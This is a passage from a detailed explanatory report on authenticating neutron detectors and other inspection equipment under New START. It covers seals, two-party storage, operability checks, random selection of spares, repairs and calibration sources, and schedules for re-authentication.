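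The parties strengthened this last layer in September 2012 through the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the joint body that settled practical questions under the treaty. The commission's *Agreement Number 4* (2012) let the inspecting party put special tamper-detection seals on the containers that held its counters and bring equipment to examine those seals later. Both the seals and the equipment had to be makes that either country could buy commercially, and the host had 30 days to consent or to refuse with reasons. Inspectors could use the equipment only at the point of entry, with an escort present, and had to take it with them when they left so that the host did not hold it between visits.

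The agreement had two disadvantages for the inspecting party. If the seals showed tampering, the team leader had to give the escort the supporting data before leaving the country, so a host that had tampered with the equipment would learn how the inspectors had detected it. The agreement also excluded the container that held the calibration source, but a team could solve this problem by bringing a fresh source, as the Annex allowed.

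### Detectors that the host supplies

Storage keeps a device in whatever condition it arrived, so it matters who built it. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the American government prepared for the Senate, explains that inspectors would use their own detectors, as under START, unless the commission agreed to use the host's. None of the eight agreements the commission signed between 2012 and 2017 approved the host's detectors. The procedure for host-supplied detectors still shows what two nuclear powers were prepared to accept from each other.

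The host first handed over one unit of each model for the inspecting party to buy or examine, along with documents on the equipment's design and physical principles. The inspecting party had 30 days to accept or refuse. If it bought the sample, it could presumably take it apart in its own laboratory. This was the closest look it would get at the equipment, but the sample was not the unit it would later rely on.

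After acceptance, the host brought between one and three sets to each point of entry. The inspecting party's representatives could partly disassemble each set there while the host's representatives watched, as long as they used non-damaging methods and the set still worked afterwards. On request, the host also supplied a neutron source with agreed characteristics. The inspecting party could confirm with a dosimeter that the source emitted neutrons, but the Annex gave it no explicit right to measure the source's strength independently. The host could then run its own operability check to make sure the examination had not damaged the sets.

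The inspecting party could seal both the carrying cases and the tamper-proof containers around them. The host supplied these containers, which went into the two-party store. The rule for batteries was looser. The host could bring spare and rechargeable ones, and the inspectors had only the right to view them. According to the American analysis, this was because the parties expected to replace batteries routinely, unlike the other components. Routine replacement also made batteries one of the few parts that could enter a set after the examination, and a modern battery pack can contain electronics.

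When an inspection team landed, it examined the containers and the equipment inside in the presence of the host's escorts. It then chose one or more of the stored sets and had up to four hours to confirm that they worked. At the missile or bomber base, the inspectors checked at least one detector again. The escorts took the actual readings while the inspectors watched.

### Detectors that the inspecting party supplies

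When the inspecting party supplied the detectors, the host's experts examined them, and the inspectors had the right to test the sets before leaving the point of entry in case the examination had damaged them. The parties followed this process for a new generation of American counters. Sandia built fewer than 24 sets, and Russian experts examined the equipment for 30 days. Sandia announced the equipment in February 2018, shortly after American inspectors first used it in Russia.

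In April 2017, the commission revised the treaty's equipment list to allow the new counters and added controls on access. Each party could put its own seals on the carrying cases while the equipment was in the host country, and could remove them only while the other watched. The agreement also barred any counter found to measure radiation other than neutrons. The host's seals and this ban both addressed the host's concern that an inspector's counter might collect more information than the treaty allowed.

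Under the Annex, the two procedures compare as follows.

| Stage | Host supplies the detectors | Inspecting party supplies the detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Sample before first use | One unit of each model, with design documents | One unit of each model, except the calibration source |
| Examination at the point of entry | By the inspecting party, within an agreed time | By the host, within eight hours |
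| Storage containers | Host provides them | Inspecting party provides them |
| Choice on arrival | One or more stored sets | One stored set, or an extra set the team has brought |
| Use of a neutron source in checks | At the first check, then at most once every two years unless the parties agree otherwise | At every check |
| Standard for the source reading | The previous source check | The laboratory value marked on the detector |
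| All containers show tampering | Team may re-examine the sets, with a delay of up to 12 hours | Team may use the extra set |
| Containers intact, but no set works | Team records the fact and the inspection continues | Team may use the extra set |

If a store was compromised, an inspecting party could fly in a spare counter of its own, but it had no such replacement for host-supplied detectors because every set came from the host.

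### Working through an operability check

The operability check began with background radiation, the low level of neutrons present everywhere. Inspectors took two counts, and the detector passed this stage if they differed by no more than 30 percent of their average. Suppose the counts are 40 and 55. Their average is 47.5 and their difference is 15:

15 ÷ 47.5 = 0.316, or about 32 percent

This is just over the limit, so the inspectors take a third count and compare it with whichever earlier count is closer. If the third count is 50, the closer one is 55. The difference is now 5 and the average of the pair is 52.5:

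5 ÷ 52.5 = 0.095, or about 10 percent

The detector passes, and the inspectors record 52.5 as the background. If the third count had differed from the closer of the first two by more than 30 percent, they would have treated the equipment as inoperable.

The procedure includes a third count because radioactive counts vary by chance. With a true background of about 47 counts, a sound detector would fail the first comparison roughly one time in seven. The third count keeps inspectors from rejecting many sound detectors, but it also makes the test lenient. For example, after readings of 40 and 55, any third count from 30 to 74 would pass.

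Every check of an inspector-supplied detector included a sensitivity test with the calibration source. For a host-supplied detector, the parties used the source at the first examination, placing it one metre from the detector unless they agreed on another distance, and recorded the result. After that, they could repeat the source test no more than once every two years unless they agreed otherwise, and checks in between used only background radiation.

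A host-supplied detector passed a repeat source check if the result was within 15 percent of the previous one. If the source had added 400 counts to the background last time, anything from 340 to 460 would pass this time. Because each check was compared with the previous one rather than the first, small losses could accumulate. A detector that lost 15 percent of its sensitivity before each of four successive checks would pass them all and end, after eight years, with just over half its original sensitivity. An inspector-supplied detector could not drift unnoticed in this way, because it was checked against a fixed laboratory value.

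### When a container or seal shows tampering

Under New START, a team that found signs of entry on every container of host-supplied detectors could repeat the original examination, including the partial disassembly, on one set or all of them. The team did not have to name the site it wanted to inspect until it had finished and the host had confirmed that the equipment still worked. However, the delay could not exceed 12 hours, and inspectors using non-damaging methods might well miss a replaced chip in that time.

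If at least one container was intact and the set inside it worked, the inspectors had to use a set that met both conditions, whatever had happened to the others. This was reasonable if one container had been damaged by accident. But it also meant that if two of the three sets showed evidence of tampering, the inspectors had no right to a delay to re-examine the third.

For inspector-supplied detectors, the remedy was to use the extra set. START had the same rule for tampered containers, but its own 12-hour limit applied when the containers were intact and none of the sets inside worked. The host could then examine the team's extra set at length, delaying the inspection by up to 12 hours.

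Under the 2017 agreement, if a seal on a carrying case broke or went missing on the way to the inspection site or during the visit, the heads of the inspection and escort teams decided together, based on the circumstances, whether to keep using the detectors. Either party could ask for another operability check, at a place the host chose. This check tested only whether the detectors worked, and the agreement offered no other test after such a lapse in custody.

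New START's rules were even milder for the satellite receivers that inspectors used to confirm the location of missile silos. The host supplied two receivers, and the inspectors could test them at the point of entry against known reference points. The host's escort chose one point from an agreed list of four, and an inspector chose another. At each point the reading had to match the known position to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, about 370 metres from north to south. The inspectors then sealed the receivers in a case, which stayed in the escort's custody until the team reached the silo.

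If the inspectors found the seal broken at the silo, they recorded it and continued the inspection. The broken seal did not give them the right to repeat the test at the reference points or demand another receiver. The difference probably exists because a false position would be easier to catch by other means than a false neutron count, since silos do not move and each side could photograph the other's from space.

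### Function, custody and the hidden switch

Under the Annex, the aim for host-supplied detectors was certainty about "the operability of the radiation detection equipment and the validity of its readings". The Annex defined operability in numbers but provided no equivalent test of validity. Two background counts within 30 percent of each other were "sufficient confirmation" that a detector worked, so at most visits an inspector who doubted the detector had no right to insist on a test with a radiation source.

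A background check compares the detector only with itself. A detector that has lost half its sensitivity will count about half as many neutrons in both measurements and can still pass. A counter that displays 45 and then 48 regardless of its detector's signal can also pass.

At the base, such a counter would clear a warhead. The escorts measured the background at least 50 metres from the missile or bomber, and the inspectors calculated a comparison number by adding four times the square root of the background. With a background of 50:

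50 + 4 × √50 = 78.28, rounded up to 79

An object counted as non-nuclear if two readings beside it averaged 79 or less, so any object would pass if the counter never displayed more than about 50.

A source check would expose a fake this crude, but not a switch designed around the known test conditions. In this case, the host had supplied both the source and the detector.

The fault to worry about is one that lets a detector pass every test and then read low beside a warhead, because only such a fault would help the host cheat. Under New START, the host used the detector to show that an object on a missile or bomber was not a warhead. A broken detector did not help the host, since the inspection would go on without any reading to support the host's declaration.

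Physical examination was more promising. Partial disassembly might reveal an extra circuit board, but it does not show what software a chip contains. This limit mattered particularly for Russia's counters, because the Annex listed service software and computer adapters among their accessories and required the installed software to offer both a search mode and a timed count. Yet the documents a host had to hand over with its sample did not include the source code.

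The satellite receivers had an even more convenient trigger, because a receiver works out its own position. The host had chosen the four reference points, and both sides knew their coordinates, so software could give the correct position at all of them and a false one near a particular silo. Letting the inspector choose a second reference point from the list would not help.

If the containers and seals are intact and the inspecting party trusts them, custody establishes that the equipment set is the one the party last saw. This is useful when the inspecting party built the set and authenticated it at home, because that authentication still holds. It is much less useful when the host built the set and the inspectors have only ever seen it partly disassembled, because two-key storage would also preserve any hidden switch already in it. This is a good reason for the treaty's preference for inspector-supplied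 equipment.

### Since the treaty expired

New START inspections never resumed after the pandemic, and the right to conduct them ended when the treaty expired in February 2026. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded that month, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a successor. By August there was little sign of progress. *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian daily Kommersant, reported that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a time and that Washington had declined, preferring a better agreement that included China. The article's source said the two countries were holding no dialogue.

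*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said at the end of September that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday". Peskov expected them to take a long time because of the expert work involved. In November, the leaders of Russia, China and the United States agreed at a summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, but such an agreement does not restore any right to inspect.

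The storage rules lapsed along with the inspections. The commission's agreements on seals and access were to last only as long as the treaty, and the two-party rule in the Annex was part of the treaty. If either country still has counters in the other's storerooms, the host no longer has a treaty obligation to wait for a witness before opening the door. The owner would be wise to treat those counters as having been in the host's sole custody.

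## Choosing among spares and handling repairs

Seals and two-key stores protect a particular device in a building that the host controls. Inspectors depend on them less when they can choose among several identical devices. They pick one at random to use and another to take home for private examination, in which one party studies the device alone in its own laboratory. A host that wants to cheat must then decide which devices to alter before it knows where each will go. Kouzes and Fuller consider random selection perhaps the most powerful tool for authentication.

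### Selection and private examination

*Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, a 2010 Los Alamos paper by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, describes the basic procedure. The host presents several copies of a component or a whole system. The inspectors randomly choose one or more to measure with, and one or more to study later at home. If the copies are identical and stay that way, whatever the inspectors learn about the copies they study also holds for those in use.

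With this method, inspectors do the difficult work in their own laboratory, where they can take months, cut open chips and trace every signal, rather than at the airport, where New START allowed only partial disassembly. In a later Los Alamos paper, MacArthur and colleagues (2012) suggest that even the simplest laboratory test, checking that the unit exactly matches its documented design, could be very useful.

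In the 2012 procedure, the host certifies every unit in the pool before the inspectors choose, so it can accept whichever one they pick. The host has the last private access to the unit in use, and the inspectors get private access to its twin. Any remaining units are stored as spares under both parties' seals.

The unit that the inspectors examine is not used with secret material afterward. The host will not measure a warhead with a device that the inspectors were the last to have alone, and if the host certified the unit again in private, the inspectors would have gained nothing by examining it. Every selection therefore uses up at least one spare. The host has less reason to object to reuse in most nuclear safeguards work, where the measurements involve no weapon secrets.

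The host may also refuse to release the unit that took the measurement because it might retain classified data. One of the 2012 paper's design principles is that the system stores nothing sensitive once it is off, which would make such a release easier to negotiate.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes a method for comparing warheads without revealing their design. The host makes a collection of detectors and records how efficiently each responds to neutrons. The inspector chooses some for the inspections and can take all the others home to check the host's figures.

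### The odds with ten units

Suppose the pool holds ten units and the inspectors use one and examine one. The host has secretly altered some of them, and it succeeds if the unit in use is altered and the examined unit is not. If *k* is the number of altered units:

chance of success = (k ÷ 10) × ((10 − k) ÷ 9)

If the host alters five of ten units and the inspectors randomly choose one to use and another to examine, the chance that they use an altered unit and examine an unaltered one is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28 percent. This is the host's best chance, because altering fewer units makes the inspectors less likely to use an altered one, and altering more makes them more likely to examine one.

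If the inspectors examine three units, the host succeeds only if all three are clean. Its best choice is now to alter two units. The chance that the inspectors use one of these is 2/10, and the chance that the other is not among the three they examine from the remaining nine is 6/9. The host's chance of success is therefore about 13 percent.

| Units altered | One examined: host succeeds | One examined: inspectors find an alteration | Three examined: host succeeds | Three examined: inspectors find an alteration |
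|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10% | 10.0% | 30% |
| 2 | 17.8% | 20% | 13.3% | 53% |
| 3 | 23.3% | 30% | 12.5% | 71% |
| 4 | 26.7% | 40% | 9.5% | 83% |
| 5 | 27.8% | 50% | 6.0% | 92% |
| 6 | 26.7% | 60% | 2.9% | 97% |

In the remaining cases, the inspectors use a clean unit and find no tampering. The risk of discovery may deter a host more than the modest chance of success attracts it. A host that alters five units has a 28 percent chance of success, but also a 50 percent chance that proof of its tampering goes to the inspectors' laboratory.

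As the top row shows, a host that alters a single unit has a 10 percent chance of success even if the inspectors take home all nine others to examine. Only a bigger pool lowers that figure. To hold the host's chance to 5 percent, the parties would need 20 units, and the inspectors would have to examine ten of them.

These odds apply to a single selection. If every visit takes two fresh units from the same pool of ten, one to use and one to examine in the laboratory, five visits will empty the pool, and a single altered unit is as likely to be used as examined. Over the life of a pool, the ratio of units examined to units used therefore matters more than the odds in any one selection. If three units are examined for each one used, the altered unit has a one in four chance of being used.

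Inspectors should also choose which items to measure before they draw a unit. The host can see which unit they drew and knows which ones it altered. If it can still decide what to place in front of the detector, it can wait to cheat until an altered unit is drawn.

### When the assumptions fail

These figures assume that private examination always finds an alteration, that the selection is truly random, and that nobody can swap or change a unit afterwards.

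If an examination finds the alteration only half the time and only one unit is examined, the host can alter all ten and succeed half the time. Examining three would cut its best chance to about 23 percent if each examination had an independent chance of finding the alteration. But a laboratory that overlooks an alteration in one unit will probably overlook the same alteration in the next two, in which case the host's chance stays near 50 percent.

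MacArthur and colleagues accept in the 2010 paper that the method depends on inspectors being able to validate a unit completely, but believe that full reverse engineering is possible with enough time and access. A simple design makes this more plausible. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) proposes a signal-processing system made of about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, each about a centimetre in size. Inspectors could X-ray each one, cut it open or test it on a bench against an agreed circuit diagram. The proposal leaves open how much destructive testing the parties should do. It also does not cover the detector, the high-voltage supply or the cables, so a host could alter any of those without altering the boards in the pool.

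A less obvious problem is that people choose predictably. They tend to reach for the nearest box or avoid one with a dent, and a host can learn these habits. If the host knows that inspectors always take their examination unit from the front five of the ten, it can alter the back five. Inspectors who then choose randomly among the remaining nine will use an altered unit 56 percent of the time but never examine one. Rolling a ten-sided die to choose the examination unit avoids this. So does having each party secretly write down a digit, adding the two and using the last digit of the sum. As long as one party picks its digit at random, the other cannot steer the result.

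A host that can swap the examination unit for a clean one on the way to the airport can alter all ten units without being caught. The host could also wait until after the selection and alter the unit in use, if it can open it. The 2012 paper therefore makes the inspectors responsible for custody of both units from selection, one until the measurement and the other until it reaches their laboratory. The 2010 paper notes that maintaining custody is especially hard for a large system deep inside the host country.

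Even so, selection greatly shortens the time that seals must protect a counter, which would otherwise include every month in storage between visits. An alteration made during storage would have to survive both the draw and the examination, so the seals need only hold from the draw to the measurement and on the journey home.

### Buying enough spares

New START allowed at most three stored sets at a point of entry. If inspectors used one and examined another, the host would have a one-in-three chance of getting a tampered set into use undetected. A pool of ten at just one airport would have taken a large share of the new American sets that Sandia built. The laboratory's arms control technology manager said a private company could not profitably design and produce so few. Design presumably accounts for much of the cost, so each extra set should cost less than the average.

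Dividing the equipment into modules also saves money. The 2010 paper describes a neutron detector made of six polyethylene slabs, with a gamma-ray detector underneath. Inspectors could draw one slab for examination instead of a whole instrument, and a slab is easier to carry home. If they can take a module home, its size matters more than its complexity, because they will have time to study a complicated circuit. But the modules should not be too small, since small items are easier to lose track of.

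Kouzes and Fuller suggest buying a large stock at the start and drawing from it throughout the system's life. Inspectors could repeat the draw before every use for the cheap chips that hold the software. The 2012 paper warns that selection and the custody it requires can become "cumbersome and expensive", and that the practicalities were not well understood at the time.

### Opening a sealed device

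Even a device that inspectors have selected and sealed correctly will eventually need to be opened. *Cybersecurity for Safeguards* (Haddal, DeLand and colleagues, 2017) follows nuclear safeguards equipment from its first specification to its retirement and lists the points at which an adversary could gain access to it, including maintenance, software updates and returns to the manufacturer. It recommends another independent vulnerability review after any modification.

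A full review after every battery change would be excessive, so the checks should match what the event could have changed. The table gives a workable minimum that builds on New START practice and the advice of Kouzes and Fuller and of Haddal and colleagues. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file.

| Event | Who should be present | What to record | What to check again |
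|---|---|---|---|
| Battery change | Both parties | Old and new seal numbers; battery model and batch | Operability; one battery from the same batch, by private examination |
| Calibration | Both parties | Which source, when it was calibrated, the readings, any setting changed | Sensitivity against the laboratory value; settings |
| Repair | Both parties | The fault; photographs; serial numbers of parts removed and fitted | The new part, through a second spare; operability |
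| Software update | Both parties | Version; hashes of the old and new software | The changed code and whatever it affects; the installed copy, bit for bit |
| Replacement of an obsolete part | Both parties, with their engineers | New drawings and parts list; a reference sample | Full authentication and certification of the new part and its connections |
| Shipment | The owner's courier; both parties when seals go on or come off | Seal numbers; names and times at each handover | Seals and photographs; the inside of the device if anything looks wrong |

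The Bilateral Consultative Commission's 2017 agreement was lenient about batteries, allowing inspectors to replace or recharge them at the point of entry, or at the base just before the operability check. Each set included 30 spares, so drawing one at random for the laboratory would have been almost no burden.

**Calibration** does not always require opening the case. If the inspectors only place a source against the detector and take readings, the device's seals stay closed and its authentication stands. Adjusting the detector is riskier, because someone who can change a setting can also make a faulty detector look accurate. The record should show the values before and after any adjustment, and the inspectors should then repeat the test.

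The 2017 agreement was stricter about repairs. Inspectors could do routine maintenance on their own counters only at the point of entry, while the host watched, and only by following the instruction manual. For any repair, they had to take the equipment out of the country. This let the inspecting party work in its own laboratory with its own parts, and the host did not have to supervise an improvised job with the case open. When a stored set failed and the team took it away, the *Annex on Inspection Activities* also required the inspecting party to tell the host the possible cause.

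Host-supplied equipment stays where it is, so replacement parts have to come from a pool of spares. Kouzes and Fuller recommend that the inspectors choose one spare at random to install and another to examine privately. The inspectors may also be able to take the failed part home. Examining it could show whether it wore out or someone damaged it, which matters because a host could break a sealed device to get it opened.

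**Software updates.** Kouzes and Fuller propose that the inspecting party review the source code, rebuild the program with the same tools as the original and confirm that the copy in the device matches the rebuilt one. Haddal and colleagues add that the software's hash should arrive by a different route from the software, such as by post if the software came over the internet. They recommend the SHA-2 family of hash functions and warn against older ones such as MD5, which attackers can exploit. Inspectors should also read the memory chip with their own equipment, because a doctored device can report the expected hash.

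**Shipment.** The risk of tampering grows as a parcel nears its user, because an adversary can be surer whose equipment it is. Haddal and colleagues advise collecting equipment directly from the manufacturer, using a trusted carrier and keeping routes and dates private. They mention that someone could modify a package at customs or other points of delay. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for a different field, has a useful list of reasons to inspect a component for tampering, such as a change in its packaging, specifications or place of manufacture. It calls for X-ray examination, material analysis and electrical testing of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards.

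Running the device for a while afterwards does not replace these checks. The IAEA typically tests unattended systems at its headquarters for 90 days before installing them, to catch early failures and configuration errors. The 90 days match the usual interval between inspectors' visits. Haddal and colleagues warn that this testing may not include a search for malicious changes, and that owners can come to trust a compromised system because it works normally throughout the test.

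### Replacing obsolete detectors

By the 2010s, Sandia's original treaty detectors were wearing out and replacement parts were hard to find. *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* reports that the team was calling retired vendors to ask whether they still had parts. This was also a security problem, because few other customers would have wanted parts for a 25-year-old treaty counter. Haddal and colleagues note that buying in a small specialist market identifies the end user and makes the purchase easier to target.

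Sandia replaced the whole design, so decades of careful custody of the old sets gave no assurance about the new ones. As both builder and inspecting party, the United States had easier work because it could control the design and manufacture from the start and did not have to search a foreign product for hidden features. The engineers ran about 1,000 tests to stress the hardware. In another test, inspectors rolled a calibrated detector down a steep hill in its case and confirmed that it still gave accurate readings. These tests checked durability and function, and would not have shown Russia whether the counter could collect secrets. Russia had to certify the equipment from scratch, which is why it conducted a 30-day examination.

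The treaty paperwork had to change too. The Annex provided three ways to replace equipment. For an identical item, the inspecting party sent a list with its inspection notice. For a different item with the same purpose and corresponding characteristics, the parties agreed through diplomatic channels before delivery. Any other replacement went to the commission. The original equipment list described the American detectors as a custom-built Sandia system using helium-3, a gas used to detect neutrons, and the counting unit as a modified Eberline ESP-2. The 2017 agreement deleted both descriptions and listed only electronic counters and neutron detectors with a counting time of 5 to 150 seconds. Sandia News' *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* dates the approval for use to May 2017, the month after the agreement.

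Russia went through the same process in 2005, under START. Scoop's *Document Signed on Replacement of Radiation Detection Equipment* (2005) reproduces the agreement from an American diplomatic cable. Five governments had to sign the agreement, because Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine were also parties to START. It specified the new Russian detectors and recording devices by model number, and also listed six spare batteries and two Casio calculators.

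A detailed list like that helps with custody because inspectors can question any item in the case that is not on it. The looser 2017 wording probably made the next replacement easier to negotiate, but the examining party had to rely more on its sample and photographs to know what belonged inside.

A large initial stock of parts would postpone the next redesign, but someone would have to guard the stock for decades. Equipment that needs less attention also helps. The new American detectors need calibration less often than the old ones, so inspectors handle them less.

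### Calibration sources

A calibration source needs the same protection as the detector, because a host that alters both can make the errors cancel. For example, a detector that has lost a sixth of its sensitivity will produce exactly the expected reading if the host substitutes a source that emits 20 percent more neutrons. The parties should seal sources, record their serial numbers and treat a gap in their custody the same way as a gap in the detector's.

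Sources also weaken as they decay. Under New START, an American set used americium-241 mixed with lithium, and a Russian set could use that or curium-244. Each source emitted about 3,000 neutrons a second, and the inspecting party calibrated it in advance. The Annex's sensitivity formula used a fixed value marked on the source. This causes little trouble for americium-241, which has a half-life of about 432 years and loses only 1.6 percent of its strength in a decade. Curium-244 has a half-life of about 18 years, so after roughly four years a working detector tested with it would fall outside the 15 percent tolerance unless someone had updated the marking or replaced the source. An inspector who did not know the calibration date could wrongly conclude that the detector was failing or had been tampered with.

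Kouzes and Fuller recommend that inspectors measure the sources independently, on a separate system that shows the raw data, and choose at random among several sources for tests on site. Inspectors who cannot bring a fresh source from home, as New START allowed, could test every stored source against every detector. A source that reads low on all the detectors has changed, and a detector that reads low with all the sources is faulty. To hide a change, a host would then have to alter everything in the store by matching amounts.

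In 2012, MacArthur and colleagues raised the possibility of replacing radioactive sources with a pulse generator, which feeds artificial detector signals into the electronics. Its signals would not decay, and inspectors could switch between patterns. It would test everything except the detectors, which would still have to be tested with a radioactive source. The generator is also an electronic device that a host could alter between visits, so inspectors would have to keep it in custody too.

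## Deciding when a device must be authenticated again

Authentication has no fixed lifetime. It lasts as long as the evidence of undisturbed custody is good enough for the measurement the inspectors are about to make. A counter kept for three years in a two-key store, behind a seal the inspectors trust, may need only a look at the seal and an operability check. One left unsupervised with the host's technicians for a single night may need a full examination. Time still matters, because a longer interval gives the host more opportunities to tamper and because seals and batteries age.

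The more a host could gain from a false reading, the better the evidence must be. Inspectors did not measure warheads with detectors under New START. If they did so under another treaty, a doctored detector would be far more useful to a host, and the same intact seal would justify less trust. Kouzes and colleagues recommend that the inspecting party first ask how a host could falsify the equipment's readings, how likely the host is to use each method, and what it would lose if caught. The party can then judge how much checking is reasonable.

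They treat the answers as secret because a host that does not know every check cannot prepare for them all. But they also want both parties to agree beforehand on the procedures for each system, which is hard to reconcile with secrecy. One way to do both is to negotiate the right to a long list of checks and decide privately which to carry out on each visit.

### Three rules for the schedule

The most cautious rule is to re-authenticate before every use. Inspectors then rely very little on custody, because a new examination would have to miss anything the host did during storage. Kouzes and Fuller thought that some intermittently used equipment might need this. A full examination on every visit is rarely practical, so the rule suits checks that take minutes. New START gave inspectors four hours to check stored sets of host-supplied detectors on arrival, and whenever inspectors open a case,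 the host has reason to certify the device again.

A fixed interval, such as a full examination every second year, is easy to write into a treaty and to budget for. (New START's two-year limit on source tests of host-supplied detectors was different because it capped how often the tests could happen and set no minimum.) But the host knows the date, so it can alter the device the day after one examination, benefit from false readings for two years and restore the device before the next.

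Choosing the dates at random removes that advantage without increasing the average number of examinations. Suppose the inspectors can do a full examination on one visit in five, the examination would find any alteration, and the host has found a way past the seals. If the examination always falls on the fifth visit, a host that needs one false reading can get it on any of the first four visits without risk. If every visit instead has a one-in-five chance of a full examination, the host has a 20 percent chance of being caught each time it presents an altered device, and a 59 percent chance if it does so on four visits. The inspectors should make the draw after the host has presented the device, when it is too late to restore it.

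An event-based rule limits re-authentication to cases where something has changed. Kouzes and colleagues consider re-authentication necessary after any repair or upgrade. Ordinary computer security has a similar rule. *SR-10*, a guide by the security company UpGuard to one of the US government's standard controls, explains that organisations must inspect equipment for tampering after it leaves areas they control. A treaty counter is outside such areas most of the time, so under this control its owner would have to inspect it at almost every use.

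An event-based rule works only if somebody notices the event, so it does not protect against the host inspectors most need to worry about, one that opens the case without leaving a trace.

A newly found weakness is an unusual event because nothing has happened to the device itself. If a laboratory works out how to open a type of seal without leaving marks, every clean reading of that type becomes weaker evidence, including readings from years before, because the host may already have known the method. White, Parada and colleagues (2024), in *Puck Passive Loop Seal*, note that the longer a seal design stays in service, the longer an adversary can exploit any weakness in it. The IAEA's old metal seal is an obvious example.

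The payments industry revises its requirements for similar reasons. Banks use hardware security modules, tamper-resistant computers that hold the keys protecting card PINs. The industry's standards body, the PCI Security Standards Council, announced in *PCI SSC Publishes PCI PTS HSM v5.0* that under the new version a module may no longer use TDES, an older cipher, for its own security. The design of a module that relies on TDES in this way no longer meets the current standard, even though the module has not physically changed.

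Combining the rules makes sense for most treaty equipment. Inspectors can do quick checks before every use, deeper checks on randomly chosen visits, and a full re-authentication after a repair, a gap in custody or the discovery of a weakness that affects the device.

### What each check can miss

Many checks fall between a glance at a seal and full re-authentication. Kouzes and colleagues give examples of checks for three levels of confidence. For modest confidence, inspectors read passive seals, test the device with randomly chosen sources and confirm that the crucial documents are complete. For medium confidence, they also compare selected parts of the hardware and software with the documents, and use powered seals on some rooms and equipment. For higher confidence, they compare all the hardware and software, keep the equipment under video surveillance and run a full programme of tests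 at home. The working group stresses that these are only examples, and that completing the steps listed for a level is not enough by itself to reach it.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the seals | Someone opened the container or case | Skilled resealing; entry by another route; a switch already inside when the seal went on |
| Comparing software with a reference copy | Any change to the stored program | Altered circuits; a chip that supplies a false copy when read; a flaw in the reference itself |
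| Photographing circuit boards | Added, missing or exchanged parts | A chip with a familiar casing and a different interior; changes hidden beneath other parts |
| Testing with sources the host has not seen | Damage, drift, and fakes tuned to the usual sources | A switch whose trigger none of the sources reproduces |
| Removing modules for study | Most changes inside those modules | Changes in the parts left behind; changes made later |

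Inspectors need not build the reference copy of a mass-market program from source code. Kouzes and Fuller suggest buying a copy anonymously and comparing it with the installed one. A seller who does not know that the buyer is an inspectorate has no reason to supply a special version.

For hardware, they consider photographs down to the level of individual boards more effective than inspection by eye. Inspectors can compare the photographs with those in the documentation and with a duplicate at home. The duplicate also shortens the site visit, because engineers who have traced its signals in their own laboratory know which parts to examine closely and which few electrical measurements to repeat on the real device.

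Testing with new sources works better the more the sources resemble the items under inspection, and Kouzes and Fuller want some of them to. Kouzes and colleagues add that inspectors should be able to test under a range of normal and abnormal operating conditions. Equipment with an information barrier is harder to test because it may have two modes: an open mode that displays data, for tests with unclassified sources, and a secure mode that shows only a pass or a fail, for classified items. If any part of the instrument can detect the mode, a hidden switch can make the instrument work correctly in open mode and give false results in secure mode, and no open-mode test will expose it. The working group therefore insists that the measurement system must have no means of detecting its mode.

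Removing modules gives the inspecting party the most information. An unused spare shows only what the host supplied, but a module that has been working in the device also shows whether earlier readings can be trusted. Kouzes and Fuller allow for this where appropriate, with the inspectors installing a randomly chosen spare and taking home the module it replaces.

### The Los Alamos study of in-plant instruments

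Engineers were already comparing ways to authenticate instruments in the early 1980s. Large reprocessing, fuel fabrication and enrichment plants needed more measurements than IAEA inspectors could make with portable equipment, so the agency was studying whether inspectors could use readings from instruments that plant operators ran and maintained. *Authentication of Nuclear Material Assays Made with In-Plant Instruments* (Hatcher, Hsue and Russo, 1982) examined how an inspector could know that these readings were correct.

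The Los Alamos team cautions that a strange reading is more likely to come from a broken instrument or an operator's mistake than from tampering, so inspectors should first use routine quality control to remove ordinary errors. The team then lists four forms of tampering. A host could disable the instrument at a crucial moment, shift its calibration, add noise to widen its errors, or vary its performance in real time. Its example of real-time tampering is a "button under the table", a hidden switch that a person uses to make the instrument read correctly for standards and incorrectly for the plant's own material.

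In what Hatcher and colleagues call external authentication, inspectors do not examine the inside of the instrument. The instrument measures all the items and the inspectors secure the data. They then remeasure a random sample of the items with their own equipment or at the IAEA's laboratory. Hatcher and colleagues compare this to customs officers, who ask travellers to declare their goods and then search a few of the travellers. If the instrument gives false values for ten of 100 containers and the inspectors remeasure ten at random, the chance that they include at least one of the false ones is about 67 percent.

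External authentication largely avoids the problem of custody between visits, because it tests the results the instrument gave on the day, whatever happened to the instrument beforehand. But inspectors must guard the items until they have chosen which ones to check, and they need a trusted, independent way to measure them. They have no such method for warheads, and if they had one, they would use it instead of the doubtful instrument.

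Where external authentication is impractical, inspectors have to test the instrument itself, which the paper calls internal authentication. Los Alamos considered nine techniques for detecting real-time tampering this way. Several rely on clever choices of what to measure, and each has a gap:

- **Protected standards** are reference materials that the IAEA keeps under its own control. They expose a shifted calibration, but not a switch that recognises standards.
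- **Blind samples** are ordinary plant samples whose identity the inspectors conceal during measurement, or when they measure them a second time. The technique shows how repeatable the readings are. An instrument that reads everything 10 percent low will give the same wrong answer twice and pass.
- **Blind standards** go into the queue with the plant's samples, and nobody learns which items they were until the measurements are over. This tackles the switch directly, since it can no longer tell when to behave. The difficulty is making sure that the host has no covert way of spotting a standard, such as its weight or its container.
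- **Add-a-gram** means measuring a sample, adding a standard of known mass and measuring the two together.

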